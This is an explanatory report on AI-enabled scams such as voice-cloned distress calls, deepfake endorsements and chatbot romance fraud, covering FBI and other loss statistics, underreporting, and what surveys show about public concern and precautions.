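# Public complacency about AI-enabled scams, and what changes how people see and handle the risk

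## What are AI-enabled scams, and what counts as complacency about them?

An AI-enabled scam is a deception for money in which the criminal uses AI to produce the voice, image, video, text or false identity presented to the victim. The voice on the phone may be a voice clone, which is synthetic speech that a program builds from a recording of a real person. The face in an advertisement may be a deepfake, which is AI-made or AI-altered audio, image or video of something that did not happen. *ScamGPT* (Swartz, Marwick and Larson, 2025), a primer for the research institute Data & Society, defines a scam as fraud in which the deceived victim willingly sends money or shares personal information. Unlike a burglar, a scammer needs the victim's cooperation, so public attitudes to scams matter more than attitudes to most crimes.

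Swartz and colleagues also write that the public largely doesn't know how convincing cloned voices and deepfake videos have become, or that criminals use them to steal. People who call the public complacent usually mean something like this, but being unaware, unworried and unprepared are different conditions.

### How a distress scam with a cloned voice runs

In a distress scam, or grandparent scam, a caller poses as a relative in an emergency who needs money at once. To clone the relative's voice, the caller needs a recording. Social media videos and voice messages are enough, and publicly available apps can work from less than a minute of audio, according to *Whose voice is it anyway?* (2026) from the ADM+S Centre, an Australian research centre on automated decision-making. The caller also needs people to target. When Canadian police searched a Quebec call centre in June 2024, they found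 lists of elderly Americans on one man's desk, with addresses, phone numbers, ages and annual incomes. This detail comes from court records used in *Canadian man detained in connection with “grandparent scam” indictment* (2026), a notice from the IRS, the US tax authority, whose investigators worked on the case.

Making the clone takes little skill, and once it exists, the scammer types the words and the program speaks them. Consumer Reports, an American consumer organisation, assessed six cloning products in *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?* On four of them, its researchers easily copied a voice from public audio, with no technical check that the speaker had agreed. Four of the six made custom clones for free, as Axios' *AI voice-cloning scams* reported. The Consumer Federation of America (2026) has since complained to regulators that one of the six companies,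 Speechify, relies on little more than a consent tick-box.

Sharon Brightwell, who lives near Tampa, Florida, answered a call that appeared to come from her daughter's number. She heard what sounded like her daughter, crying that she had been texting while driving and had hit a pregnant woman. A man then took over the phone, said he was the daughter's attorney and asked for $15,000 in cash for bail. "I know my daughter's cry," Brightwell said afterwards in The Independent's *Woman conned out of $15K after AI clones daughter’s voice*.

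The scammer wants a payment that the victim will struggle to trace or reverse. *Examples of Family Emergency Scams*, guidance from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, lists wire transfers, cryptocurrency, payment apps and gift card numbers as the usual choices. Brightwell's caller asked for cash, which Brightwell put in a box and gave to a driver who came to her house.

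The caller must also keep the victim from talking, because one question to the right person can end the scam. The false attorney warned Brightwell that her daughter's credit would suffer if she told her bank what the money was for. The IRS's *Seven additional Canadian nationals charged in connection with nationwide multimillion-dollar “grandparent scam”* (2026) describes prosecutors' allegations that callers told grandparents a "gag order" barred them from mentioning the arrest to anyone. Soon after Brightwell paid, another caller demanded $30,000 more. The scheme collapsed when her daughter happened to text the grandson who was sitting with Brightwell.

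Two other well-documented cases ended similarly. Deborah Del Mastro, of San Francisco, wired $5,400 to Mexico after hearing what she took for her daughter sobbing on a kidnapper's phone. She called her daughter only afterwards and found her at work (Leib, 2026, *Woman loses thousands to scammer using suspected AI to mimic daughter's voice*). Gary Schildhorn, a Philadelphia lawyer, was about to wire money to his son's supposed attorney when his real son phoned. In all three cases, the parent heard a familiar voice crying, but a stranger handled the money.

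That division of labour does not depend on cloning. The Vermont indictments allege that people posing as a grandchild, an attorney and a bail bondsman targeted victims in Vermont and more than 40 other states between 2021 and 2024. The prosecutors do not mention AI. A victim's certainty about a voice is therefore weak evidence that anyone cloned it, and the published accounts of the Brightwell and Del Mastro cases include no technical confirmation. A cloned voice removes one of the few reasons for doubt that the old script left open.

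### What AI adds to other frauds

Distress calls that use cloned voices get much of the attention but account for little of the reported losses. According to PPC Land, a marketing news site, the FBI linked just over $5 million of reported losses in 2025 to these scams, compared with $632 million for investment fraud that involved AI.

In investment fraud, scammers use AI to fake endorsements. Deepfake videos of Elon Musk circulated on Facebook in 2023 to promote a trading platform whose customers could never withdraw their money. In business email fraud, scammers use AI to write a payment request in an executive's style, and can follow it with a phone call in a cloned voice. Scammers targeting the British design firm Arup also faked a video call. An employee who had doubts about an email joined the call with what looked like the company's chief executive and other senior staff, and then sent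 HK$200 million in 15 transfers.

In romance fraud, AI keeps up an affectionate conversation in the victim's own language for weeks. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) interviewed 145 insiders from scam compounds in Southeast Asia and concluded that the compounds already use language models widely. Most of the insiders were low-level workers, many of them trafficked. The researchers also had 22 volunteers exchange messages for a week with a human operator and a language model, both presented as human. The volunteers reported trusting the model more and complied with 46% of its requests, compared with 18% of the human's. The sample was small, but the model did better than the human at this kind of conversation, which takes up most of the compounds' labour.

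Most AI-enabled scams are less dramatic than these. Swartz and colleagues describe a fictional but typical case in which a woman loses about $800 to a fake PayPal email with perfect grammar. Swartz has also argued, in UVA Today's *How is AI enhancing scams?*, that AI makes it cheap to target ordinary people with personalised attacks that once needed a research team and a rich target. One fake kidnapping in the primer brought in $750. People who think "I'm not worth the trouble" are assuming that personalised attacks cost more than they now do.

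A few schemes do not involve fooling a relative. Ramsey reported in *Scammers use AI voice cloning to make fraudulent payments* that National Trading Standards, a British consumer protection body, has found callers who conduct a fake "lifestyle survey", clone the respondent's voice from the answers and use it to set up direct debits. Other criminals defraud people who have already been scammed, which is known as revictimisation. The FBI has warned of a scheme that uses AI-generated videos and impersonates FBI staff to target earlier victims.

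### The parts of risk perception

Psychologists who study how people judge hazards divide risk perception into parts, because one part can change without the others. Perceived severity is how bad a person thinks the harm would be. Perceived susceptibility is how likely they think they are to be harmed. Worry is a feeling, and it does not always match either judgement. *When does risk perception predict protection motivation for health threats?* gives the example of people who know that a brain tumour is very unlikely but still fear one.

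Meier and Song (2025), in *Question Order Effects in Multidimensional Risk Perception Measurement*, describe a recent survey scale that adds exposure, the chance that a hazard reaches one's community. On this scale, susceptibility has the narrower meaning of the chance of harm once the hazard has arrived. For scams, exposure would be the chance of getting a scam call, and susceptibility the chance of paying. A question like "How likely are you to lose money to a scam?" combines the two, so someone might give a low answer because they expect no scam calls, or because they expect many but are sure they would recognize them.

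The distinction matters for reading polls. In the earlier studies that Meier and Song review, answers to a plain "How risky is it?" followed severity and worry more closely than either kind of likelihood. A respondent's view that scams are a grave risk is therefore weak evidence of whether they expect to be a victim. In an experiment with 1,352 people, Meier and Song also found that asking specific questions first shifted ratings of general risk towards the answers to those questions, so polls that order their questions differently are hard to compare.

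Being aware of a technique is closer to knowing about it than to fearing it. A person may know all about grandparent scams and not know that software can copy a grandson's voice. The FTC's March 2023 alert describes such a person, who has heard of the scam but is taken in because the caller "sounds just like him". A reader who signed off as a scammed senior commented under the alert, "I had no idea this was a potential issue".

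Beliefs about the precaution also matter. Response efficacy is the belief that a recommended precaution works, and self-efficacy is the belief that one can carry it out. Someone might think a code word is pointless, or think it is a good idea but expect to forget it in a panic. *Age Group Differences in Household Accident Risk Perceptions* considers both beliefs as influences on whether people who see a hazard at home intend to remove it. Perceived risk alone is a poor guide to action. Several meta-analyses have found that it predicts health behaviour only modestly.

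### What people can do

A protective behaviour is an action that lowers the chance or the cost of a scam. For a call from a relative in trouble, the official advice comes down to four:

- **Hang up and call back on a known number.** This works however good the clone is, since the scammer does not answer the relative's phone. For calls that claim to come from a bank or other organisation, Ramsey advises using a different phone or waiting at least 15 minutes.
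- **Agree on a family code word.** The FBI's *Criminals Use Generative Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate Financial Fraud* (2024) puts this at the head of its tips. The family has to arrange it before any call comes. The FTC suggests asking a question that only the real person could answer, such as what kind of dog they have, though readers of its 2023 alert pointed out that such answers may be on social media.
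- **Ask someone else.** Another relative or a friend can often say where the missing person is. The FTC's advice is to do this even if the caller has insisted on secrecy.
- **Delay the payment.** A pause gives the other checks time to work, and a demand for gift cards, cryptocurrency or a wire transfer is itself a warning sign.

The FBI and the ADM+S Centre also recommend posting fewer recordings of oneself online. The technology chief of the security company McAfee told Axios that this is not practical for everyone.

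The agencies' advice conflicts on one point. The FBI tells people to listen closely to tone and word choice to tell a relative from a clone, while the FTC tells them not to trust the voice at all. The FBI's tip helps only if a frightened person can hear the difference. In 2025, Swartz and colleagues found very little evidence that public education or personal precautions work.

### Complacency and its three gaps

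Vaccination researchers already use surveys to measure complacency. *The Adoption of Preventive Behaviors during the COVID-19 Pandemic* treats it as a judgement about how likely and how severe harm would be, and people who feel they face little risk are unlikely to take precautions. *Beyond confidence* includes it in a questionnaire on the psychology of vaccination, which has one version about vaccines in general and another about particular vaccines.

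Complacency about AI-enabled scams is concern or precaution lower than the risk warrants. A person who feels safe isn't necessarily complacent, because their low estimate of the risk may be correct. To identify complacency, a researcher needs an independent estimate of the risk, a measure of the person's concern or precaution, and some rule for how much the risk warrants.

As a simple rule, a precaution is worth taking when it costs less than the loss it guards against multiplied by the amount it lowers the chance of that loss. Suppose agreeing on a code word takes a family five dollars' worth of time and could prevent a loss like Brightwell's $15,000. The code word is worth it if it lowers the chance of that loss by more than one in 3,000. So someone who thinks a cloned call is unlikely may be right and still have good reason to agree on a code word. Estimating the risk is harder, because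 the FBI's complaint figures count AI only where the victim mentioned it.

Attitudes can fall short of the risk in three places:

- **Between actual risk and general concern.** People may think scams a smaller problem for society than they are.
- **Between general concern and perceived susceptibility.** People may think scams a serious problem that happens to others. Psychologists call this comparative optimism, the belief that a bad event is less likely to happen to oneself than to similar people.
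- **Between concern and behaviour.** People may be worried, even on their own account, and do nothing about it.

One person can show some of these gaps and not others. Joan, an invented example, is 67 and has a grown son. She tells a pollster that AI scams worry her a great deal, and she has read about cloned voices, but she says she wouldn't fall for one because she would know her son anywhere. The two of them have no code word and have never discussed the subject, and when his name comes up on her phone she assumes it is him. A pollster would be right to describe her as alarmed after asking only about concern, relaxed after asking only about her own chances, and unprotected after asking only about her habits. She already believes that scams are common, so telling her that would add nothing. She is vulnerable to the call because she is confident she would know her son's voice, and Brightwell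 was just as sure of her daughter's.

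## How much AI-enabled fraud is there, and is it growing?

The closest thing to an official count of AI-enabled fraud is the FBI's figure for the United States in 2025, when victims whose complaints mentioned AI reported losing about $893 million. The true figure is probably higher, but nobody knows by how much. The FBI has counted these losses for only one year, so its data can't yet show whether they are growing. Measured losses from cloned voices are very small.

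### The FBI's first count

The FBI collects reports of online crime through its Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3). The *2025 IC3 Annual Report* is the first to include figures for AI. IC3 received 1,008,597 complaints in 2025, of which 22,364 (about 2.2%) were AI-related. Those complaints accounted for $893 million of the $20.877 billion in reported losses, or 4.3%.

Investment fraud explains most of that difference, because its victims lose so much. The table gives the FBI's figures for the main types of crime. The last column is the share of each type's losses that came from AI-related complaints.

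| Type of crime | AI-related complaints | AI-related losses | Share of all losses of this type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | 4,356 | $632.0 million | 7.3% |
| Business email compromise | 135 | $30.3 million | 1.0% |
| Tech support fraud | 574 | $19.5 million | 0.9% |
| Confidence and romance fraud | 626 | $19.0 million | 2.0% |
| Employment fraud | 691 | $12.6 million | 3.5% |
| Government impersonation | 260 | $7.1 million | 0.9% |
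| Extortion | 1,764 | $2.9 million | 2.4% |
| All AI-related complaints | 22,364 | $893.3 million | 4.3% |

Distress scams are a category of confidence and romance fraud. In a passage about voice cloning, the FBI puts losses from distress scams at just over $5 million, but it doesn't give the number of complaints.

The amounts for individual crime types are probably a little low. The FBI's full list of crime types covers only about 13,500 of the 22,364 AI-related complaints and $799 million of the losses. Complaints unrelated to AI show a similar gap, so the cause is probably how IC3 sorts its records.

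Reported losses averaged about $145,000 in AI-related investment complaints, compared with $118,500 in all investment complaints. AI may make these scams more lucrative, but people who lose more may also write more detailed complaints, which are more likely to mention AI.

People aged 60 and over filed 14% of the AI-related complaints and reported 39% of the losses, about $352 million. AI came up in 1.6% of all complaints from this age group, compared with 2.2% for all ages. Either criminals use AI less often on older people, or older victims are less likely to suspect it.

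### What the FBI's label catches

IC3 counts a complaint as AI-related if it "contains a reference to artificial intelligence", without requiring anyone to examine a recording, video or message. The count therefore shows how often complaints mention AI, which is a rough guide to how often criminals used it.

Many victims have no way of knowing that AI was used. Someone who spent weeks exchanging messages with a language model, believing it was a lover or a financial adviser, has no reason to mention AI to the FBI. Interviews by Gressel and colleagues with people from scam compounds suggest that scammers commonly use language models this way. The FBI attributes most cryptocurrency investment fraud, which cost Americans $7.2 billion in 2025, to organised groups in Southeast Asia, the same region as the compounds. AI therefore probably played some part in far more than $632 million of investment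 losses. The interviews can't show how much more, because they don't measure what share of the money was lost to scams that used AI.

The FBI says the more than $8 billion lost to all investment scams demonstrates that many victims do not realise how far AI may be involved. That does not follow, because the gap between this total and the losses that victims linked to AI would be the same if the other victims had never encountered AI. On these figures alone, AI-enabled investment fraud could be anywhere from well under $1 billion to $8.6 billion.

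The label can also cover scams that did not use AI. A fake trading platform may advertise an "AI trading bot" that does not exist, and a victim who describes the advertisement will mention AI. Other victims may mistake a caller's good acting for AI. The $893 million is therefore not a strict minimum, although these errors are probably smaller than the unreported losses.

Better labelling of AI-enabled scams would still not show how much AI adds to losses. A criminal who uses a chatbot to correct the grammar of an email has committed an AI-enabled scam, but the victim might have paid anyway. The losses added by AI are therefore smaller than the total losses from scams that used it, and none of the official figures separates the two.

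### How much goes unreported

Complaint data cover only the fraud that victims choose to report. A survey of the general population can also reach some of the victims who stay silent. Gallup's *United States of Scams* (2026) surveyed 5,173 American adults in January and February 2026. Gallup drew them from a panel it recruits mostly by dialling random phone numbers, so it could project their answers to the whole adult population. A coalition of companies and industry groups, including JPMorganChase, AT&T and Meta, paid for the work.

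Six percent of the adults Gallup surveyed, equivalent to about 15 million people, said a scammer had tricked them out of money in 2025. Gallup also asked about scams on others in the household, and 472 respondents described one that had happened to them or someone they lived with. In 79% of these cases, the victim had reported the scam to an organisation, most often a bank. Only 13% had reported it to the FTC or to federal law enforcement such as the FBI, and only 7% to federal law enforcement.

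When victims had told no one, the most common reason was that they had not expected a report to help recover the money. Three-quarters of respondents describing these cases gave that reason, and 58% said the victim had been unsure where to report it.

The FTC or another federal agency received reports of 20% of scams that cost victims $2,000 or more, but only 3% of those that cost less than $125. Official totals therefore miss a much larger share of the victims than of the money, so it would be a mistake to correct the FBI's total by dividing it by 7%.

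Gallup estimates that American adults lost about $68 billion to scams in 2025. The FTC's total for the year was a record $15.9 billion, or 23% of Gallup's estimate. The 13% of scams reported to the authorities would then account for 23% of the money lost, which fits the pattern of larger losses being reported more often. The comparison is loose, though, because the FTC also receives reports from state agencies and private organisations.

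Gallup's estimate is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of $33 billion to $114 billion. Even the bottom of that range is twice the FTC's total. Half of the victims lost $500 or less, and a few large losses pull up the average. Each respondent stands for roughly 52,000 adults, so one person who lost $50,000 adds about $2.6 billion to the national estimate. Respondents described only the costliest scam in their household, which would make the estimate too low, but some may have reported an older scam as happening in 2025, which would make it too high.

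Adding the FBI's and FTC's totals together could count some losses twice, because victims can report to both. The FTC's figure for investment scam losses in 2025 was $7.9 billion, according to AARP, an American organisation for older people. The FBI's was $8.6 billion, and the published totals do not show how many victims appear in both. The FBI's overall figure also includes losses by businesses and losses from crimes, such as data breaches, that this report does not count as scams.

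When Gallup asked about AI, respondents said that 12% of the scams had included AI or a deepfake, more than five times the share in the FBI's complaints. Some of the difference must come from the question, because Gallup asked every respondent about AI, while many people who file a complaint may never think to mention it. The two groups also differ, since IC3 takes complaints about threats, harassment and phishing messages that cost the recipient nothing.

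The 12% is still based on suspicions, from fewer than 60 respondents, and Gallup warns that victims may find AI hard to detect. Multiplying it by $68 billion would not give a reliable cost for AI-enabled scams, because it is a share of scams, not of money. The result would be much too high if the AI-enabled scams mostly involved small online purchases, and much too low if they were mostly investment frauds.

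### Is it growing?

Reported online crime is growing in the United States. Complaints to IC3 rose 17% in 2025, from 859,532 in 2024, a count given in HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025*. Losses rose 26%, or about $4.3 billion.

AI cannot account for most of that rise unless victims usually fail to notice its use. Even if there had been no AI-related losses in 2024, the $893 million for 2025 would explain only about a fifth of the increase. The real contribution could be larger or smaller, but the FBI has no earlier figures to compare. Its three-year table of complaints from older people leaves the AI entries for 2023 and 2024 blank because it did not collect that data.

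A full count for 2026 cannot appear before 2027. If it is higher, part of the rise may come from victims who have heard more about AI and are more likely to mention it, rather than from any change in what criminals do.

British data avoid some of these problems because they come from banks. UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026), from the trade body for British banking, includes losses that victims reported to their bank but not to the police. Its category of authorised push payment fraud, in which a criminal tricks someone into sending money, is close to what this reference calls a scam. Losses from this type of fraud rose by 19% in 2025 to £576.4 million, and the number of cases rose by 7% to 248,070. Losses from all payment fraud, including the use of stolen card details, came to £1.28 billion.

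UK Finance does not count AI-enabled cases, but its figures for each type of fraud allow a rough check, because AI ought to help with some types more than others. In CEO fraud, a criminal poses as a senior manager and tells an employee to make a payment. Voice cloning ought to help here, because the employee may well know the manager's voice. Yet CEO fraud fell to 197 cases, the fewest UK Finance has recorded, and losses halved to £5.6 million. Cases in which a criminal posed as the police or a bank fell from 29,406 in 2021 to 6,016 in 2025.

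Voice cloning has therefore not increased these frauds enough to show up in British totals. But a single fraud as large as the one against Arup, roughly £20 million, would have more than quadrupled the year's losses to CEO fraud. UK Finance's figures are also of little use for measuring distress scams, because none of its eight descriptions of scam types mentions a caller who poses as a relative.

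Losses to investment scams, by contrast, rose by 40% to £221.5 million, and losses to romance scams rose by 23% to £39.2 million, both records. Language models and faked endorsements should be most useful in these frauds, so the rise is consistent with a growing role for AI. UK Finance says fraudulent advertisements and social media posts drive investment scams, but does not say how many used AI. It also cautions that victims can take years to realise what has happened, which means many of the 2025 cases began earlier.

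In Australia, losses to investment scams and romance scams each fell by 11%, although total losses rose by 7.8% to A$2.18 billion. These figures come from the National Anti-Scam Centre's *Targeting scams* (2026), which combines reports from five organisations and removes duplicates where possible. Some of the falls may reflect how losses were categorised, because losses outside the five main categories rose by half. Even so, AI seems unlikely to be the main force behind the totals, since the same kinds of scam rose sharply in one country and apparently fell in another with the same technology. Australia's losses also remain 29.7% below their peak, according to *Continued action critical to combat fraud* from the ACCC, the consumer regulator that houses the Centre.

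The Australian figures for phone calls are more directly relevant to voice cloning. Reports of scams that began with a call were 73.7% lower in 2025 than in 2021, according to the telecoms industry body, which contributed to the National Anti-Scam Centre's publication. Phone companies have blocked billions of suspected scam calls since 2020, so a fall is unsurprising. Calls using cloned voices could still be increasing even as the total falls, but the Centre's table of combined losses does not list them separately.

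### Headlines and vendors' figures

Some writers fill this gap by blaming AI for losses that nobody has linked to it. The headline *AI Voice-Clone Scams Drive $2.18B in Australian Losses for 2025* presents the Centre's total for all kinds of scams as losses from voice cloning. The article draws on material from a company that sells personal alarms to older people.

A smaller number can mislead in the same way. Tarre (2026), in *AI voice cloning scams cost Australians AUD $25.8m*, reports a warning from Swinburne University of Technology that cloning is increasing the risk from scam calls. The headline attributes the whole amount to cloning, but the opening sentence gives it as the losses from scam calls in the first half of 2025, without specifying how many of those calls used a cloned voice. In Britain, City AM's *Fraud losses surge as scammers use AI to manipulate victims* explains the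 share of scams that start online as "reflecting scammers using AI to swindle victims", but UK Finance's data show where scams started, not which tools the scammers used.

Companies that sell fraud protection publish some of the most alarming numbers. Some of these companies claim that a quarter to a third of adults have received a deepfake call. That would be 67 million to 89 million of the 267 million adults in the United States.

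Respondents to such a poll cannot know whether a call was a deepfake. Someone who hangs up on an odd voice never learns whether software produced it. A mother who phones her daughter and finds her safe learns that the caller was an impostor, but not whether the voice was cloned. Someone completely fooled by a clone may not count the call at all. The term "deepfake" is also loose, so a respondent might apply it to an automated message in a computer-generated voice that copies nobody they know.

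Such polls measure how many people suspect that they have received a deepfake call. It would be more useful for pollsters to ask whether a caller had sounded like a particular person the respondent knew, and whether that person later denied calling. The answers would give a fair estimate of how common voice impersonation is, though not of how common voice cloning is.

Claims that deepfake fraud has grown by more than 1,000% are usually hard to interpret because the starting count may be very small. A company that detected two fakes one year and 24 the next could truthfully report growth of 1,100%. Its count would also rise if it signed up more customers or made its software more sensitive. Outsiders can't distinguish these causes from a real increase in fraud without knowing how many calls the company checked each year.

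UK Finance's publication contains a milder example that can be checked against bank data. In a foreword, the fraud-detection companies BioCatch and Nasdaq Verafin report a 62% rise in scam attempts at nine British financial institutions in 2025. Confirmed cases of authorised fraud across UK Finance's members rose by 7%. Both numbers may be right, because banks stop many attempts and the nine institutions may not be typical. But a reader who took 62% as the growth in successful scams would overstate it almost ninefold. The companies also say that criminals use AI to "scale and refine attacks", but they don't estimate how many attacks involve AI.

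### What is known about cloned voices

The FBI's $5 million is the only measured loss in these official figures that is specific to distress scams. It is 0.6% of the AI-related total and about one dollar in every 4,000 that victims reported losing to IC3. It would represent about 330 people if each had lost $15,000, as Sharon Brightwell did, or about 930 if each had lost $5,400, as Deborah Del Mastro did.

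The FBI also mentions cloned voices in connection with business email compromise and investment fraud, but its amounts for those crimes combine cloned voices with AI-generated emails, videos and chat messages. The total for voice cloning across all types of fraud is therefore unknown, even among complaints that mention AI.

We can reasonably infer from the cheap tools and victims' accounts described earlier that criminals clone voices. But we don't know how often they do it or whether they are doing it more, because no public body has published the number of cloned calls, the share of distress calls that use a clone, or how much more often a clone succeeds than an actor does.

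To answer those questions, specialists would need to examine a random sample of recordings of real scam calls. In Australia, Commonwealth Bank and the phone company TPG Telecom have begun using AI chatbots to keep scammers talking and gather information about their methods. These conversations are an obvious source of recordings, but they would miss most of the calls in question because a chatbot has no relatives for a scammer to imitate.

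Even a rough figure is enough to check whether a family code word is worth the time it takes, using the rule in the previous section. Suppose that only 7% of the money lost to voice-cloned distress calls is reported to the FBI. This is a generous correction for underreporting, since victims report large losses more often. The true loss would then be about $71 million a year, or 27 cents for each American adult. For a family of four adults, that is nearly $11 over ten years. If setting up a code word takes five dollars' worth of time, as assumed earlier, it would be worth the time if it prevented about half of that loss. A code word would also work against callers who don't use a clone and against clones that victims never recognised as such, and this estimate probably includes neither.

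## Is the public really unconcerned?

Most Americans are concerned about scams. In the best surveys, two-thirds or more of adults call them a major threat or a major problem, and most expect AI to make them more common. Fewer people know about particular techniques such as voice cloning, and few have taken the precautions that would stop a caller with a cloned voice, though lack of concern is only one of the reasons people do nothing. Of the three gaps described earlier, the surveys therefore give little support to the gap between actual risk and general concern, some to the gap between general concern and perceived susceptibility, and most to the gap between concern and behaviour.

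### How worried people say they are

The surveys that deserve the most weight use probability panels, whose members the pollster recruits at random, as Gallup does. In many cheaper polls, people volunteer to answer questions online, and the pollster adjusts the results to match the population.

*Online Scams and Attacks in America Today* (Gottfried, Park and Anderson, 2025) reports an April 2025 Pew Research Center survey of 9,397 American adults from a survey panel. Seventy-nine percent called online scams and attacks a major problem for people in the United States, and 1% said they were not a problem. Sixty-eight percent expected the increased use of AI to make them more common, 4% expected it to make them less common, and 20% were unsure.

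In early 2026, 66% of adults told Gallup that scams were a major threat to individuals, and another 32% called them a minor one. The 66% is 13 points below Pew's figure from less than a year earlier, but the two pollsters asked different questions, so the gap does not mean that concern fell by that much. Pew asked about "online scams and attacks", which includes hacking and ransomware, and used the word "problem", while Gallup asked only about scams and used the word "threat".

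In AARP's January 2026 survey, 1,696 adults, also from a probability panel, rated their worry at an average of 7.1 out of 10. They worried for themselves as well as for others. The most common concern about fraud was becoming a victim themselves, named by 30%, while 15% named a loved one becoming a victim.

People worry more about scams than about some crimes that sound more frightening. In a 2023 Gallup survey, 57% of Americans worried at least occasionally that scammers would trick them into giving out financial information, compared with 44% who worried about burglary and 37% about mugging. Germans feel more threatened by digital attacks and AI-based fraud than by violent crime or natural disasters, according to *TechnikRadar 2026* (2026), a survey by acatech, Germany's academy of science and engineering.

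Scams also come near the top when people rank their fears of AI. *America's AI Fears Exposed* (2026), an unsigned article about a poll for the Daily Mail, reports that 37% of more than 3,000 Americans put AI-powered fraud among their top three concerns. Inaccurate chatbots came next at 32%. This account is second-hand and deserves less weight than the surveys above. The polling firm, J.L. Partners, used an online sample of 1,000 registered voters in a December 2025 poll for the newspaper and a similar sample of 1,037 in January. If the 3,000 people came from monthly polls like these, they were registered voters chosen to fill quotas, not a random sample of adults.

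*What's scaring people about AI?*, a study by Travis M. for the website Clearer Thinking, reached a similar result. Participants rated scams, misinformation and authoritarian control as the most worrying of 16 possible harms. The study had only 403 participants, recruited through an online platform, according to Travis M.'s *Study Report*. Rankings like these show which AI harms people fear most, but not how strongly they fear them.

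Younger adults are the main exception to the high level of concern. Eighty percent of people aged 60 and over told Gallup that scams were a major threat, compared with 68% of those aged 40 to 59 and 51% of those under 40. Gottfried and colleagues found a similar pattern, with the share falling from nearly nine in ten among people aged 50 and over to 65% among those under 30.

Younger people are at least as likely as older people to lose money to scams. In the Pew survey, 26% of adults under 30 said they had lost money to an online scam or attack at some time, compared with 15% of those aged 65 and over. Gallup found that rates for 2025 were similar across age groups.

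Older people do have more to fear in other ways. In the FBI's AI-related complaints, people aged 60 and over reported losing about four times as much per complaint as everyone else. They are also more likely to encounter the kind of impersonation used in distress scams. In AP-NORC's *Fifty-eight percent of adults report receiving scam attempts daily* (2026), a probability survey of 1,133 Americans, 21% of scam-attempt recipients aged 60 and over had seen someone impersonate a friend or relative, compared with 6% of recipients under 30. The age difference in concern therefore partly matches a difference in risk. If general concern is too low in any group, it is most likely too low among the young.

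### What people know about AI scams

People can worry a lot about scams without knowing how AI has changed them. Starling Bank's *AI voice cloning scams could catch millions out* (2024) reports that 46% of 3,010 British adults surveyed in August 2024 had never heard of voice cloning scams. Only 30% said they would know what to look out for. More people have probably heard of voice cloning since then.

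A more recent Australian survey suggests that many people still know little about these scams. CommBank's *How good are Australians at spotting an AI-powered deepfake scam?* (2026) reports that 42% of 1,988 respondents were familiar with deepfake scams in September 2025. Comparing this with the 54% of British adults who had heard of voice cloning doesn't establish a trend or show that Australians knew less, because the surveys asked different questions. Someone who once saw a headline about cloned voices has heard of them, but may not claim to be familiar with them.

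People know the older warning signs better. In AARP's survey, 82% recognised a request to buy gift cards for an urgent financial matter as a scam, and 66% recognised the same request for bitcoin. This knowledge partly makes up for not knowing about voice cloning, because a grandmother who has never heard of it can still stop when the caller asks for gift cards. It would not have helped Sharon Brightwell, whose caller wanted cash. It may also fail when the payment method is new to the victim, since only 19% of the adults surveyed could identify a cryptocurrency ATM, a machine that exchanges cash for cryptocurrency.

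Public concern also doesn't closely match where the largest AI-related losses occur. Sixty-eight percent of the adults surveyed by Gottfried and colleagues called scams a major problem on phone calls and texts, but only about four in ten said so of cryptocurrency platforms. Most of the AI-related losses recorded by the FBI came from investment fraud, much of which involves cryptocurrency. Many people have never used a cryptocurrency platform and may have had no opinion, so the lower figure doesn't necessarily mean they think these platforms are safe.

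### Wording, prompting and sponsors

The Starling Bank survey shows how much explaining a scam can affect people's stated concern about it. After the pollster explained voice cloning scams, 79% of respondents said they were concerned about being targeted by one. Since 46% had never heard of the scam, at least 25% of the sample must have first learned of it from the survey and then said they were concerned. A journalist could use the same survey to describe the British public as oblivious, citing the 46%, or as alarmed, citing the 79%.

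Another of the bank's figures lost an important qualification as it spread. Twenty-eight percent of respondents thought a scammer had targeted them with a cloned voice in the past year, but, as with the polls of deepfake calls discussed earlier, they had no way to know. If everyone who had never heard of the scam answered no, more than half of those who had heard of it must have believed they were targets that year. The bank dropped the word "think" from the headline of its own press release, which states that scammers targeted over a quarter of adults. Abertay University's *Research underpins need for public awareness campaign to tackle AI-driven fraud* later repeated the figure without the qualification.

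Starling Bank says on its *Safe Phrases* campaign page that AI voice cloning "isn't an issue our customers have reported". This does not contradict the 28%, because few people would tell their bank about a failed scam call, but it is a reason not to treat the 28% as a count of attacks.

Polls can differ considerably even on how often people receive suspected scams. In February 2026, 58% of American adults told AP-NORC that they received them every day. In a Gallup survey that ended the day before AP-NORC's began, the share was 41%. Part of the difference may come from Gallup's method. Gallup asked about each channel separately and used the most frequent one, so a person who got a scam email on Monday, a text on Tuesday and a call on Wednesday might not count as receiving scams daily.

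People's answers about their own ability vary even more between surveys. In CommBank's survey, 89% were at least somewhat confident that they could spot an AI-generated scam. But 85% of 1,500 adults in the United States, Britain, Germany, Austria and Switzerland told the security company Malwarebytes that they could no longer tell what was real from AI-generated content. Help Net Security reported this self-assessment under the headline *9 out of 10 people can no longer distinguish real from AI-generated*, which makes it sound like a test result.

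Many of these surveys come from organisations with something to promote. Starling Bank published its figures to launch a campaign for family code words, and CommBank's press release advertises a tool for checking whether a caller really works for the bank. Malwarebytes sells security software. *Nearly two thirds (64%) say digital scams and fraud have increased* (Stanton, 2026) presents British research commissioned by Tools for Humanity, which develops a way for people to prove online that they are human.

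A sponsor can get a favorable result without falsifying anything, because it chooses the questions and which answers to headline. For these companies, a favorable result is one that shows a serious threat and an unprepared public. The finding of high concern is fairly secure, because Pew, which has no product to sell, found it too. The unfamiliarity figures of 46% and 42% are weaker, because both come from banks that were promoting their own advice.

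### Expecting to be a victim

Some surveys suggest that people see a larger risk to society than to themselves. The German digital industry association Bitkom (2026) reports a 2025 survey of 1,115 people in which 70% saw cybercrime as a high risk to Germany, but only 37% saw a high danger to themselves.

That looks like comparative optimism, but the two questions may be about different dangers. Respondents most often named foreign intelligence services as the source of the threat, and those services have more reason to attack a power grid than to steal people's savings. Someone can therefore consistently believe that Germany is in great danger and that they personally are not. The fact that only 37% saw a high danger to themselves is harder to explain, because 61% of internet users said they had been victims of cybercrime in the previous 12 months. Online shopping fraud was the most common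 experience, so perhaps many of the victims had lost little and did not consider the danger high.

The Clearer Thinking study found the same pattern for AI in general. Fifty-five percent of participants were highly concerned about its effects on society, and only 2.4% were more worried about themselves than about society. These figures cover all harms from AI, including authoritarian control, so they are weak evidence about scams.

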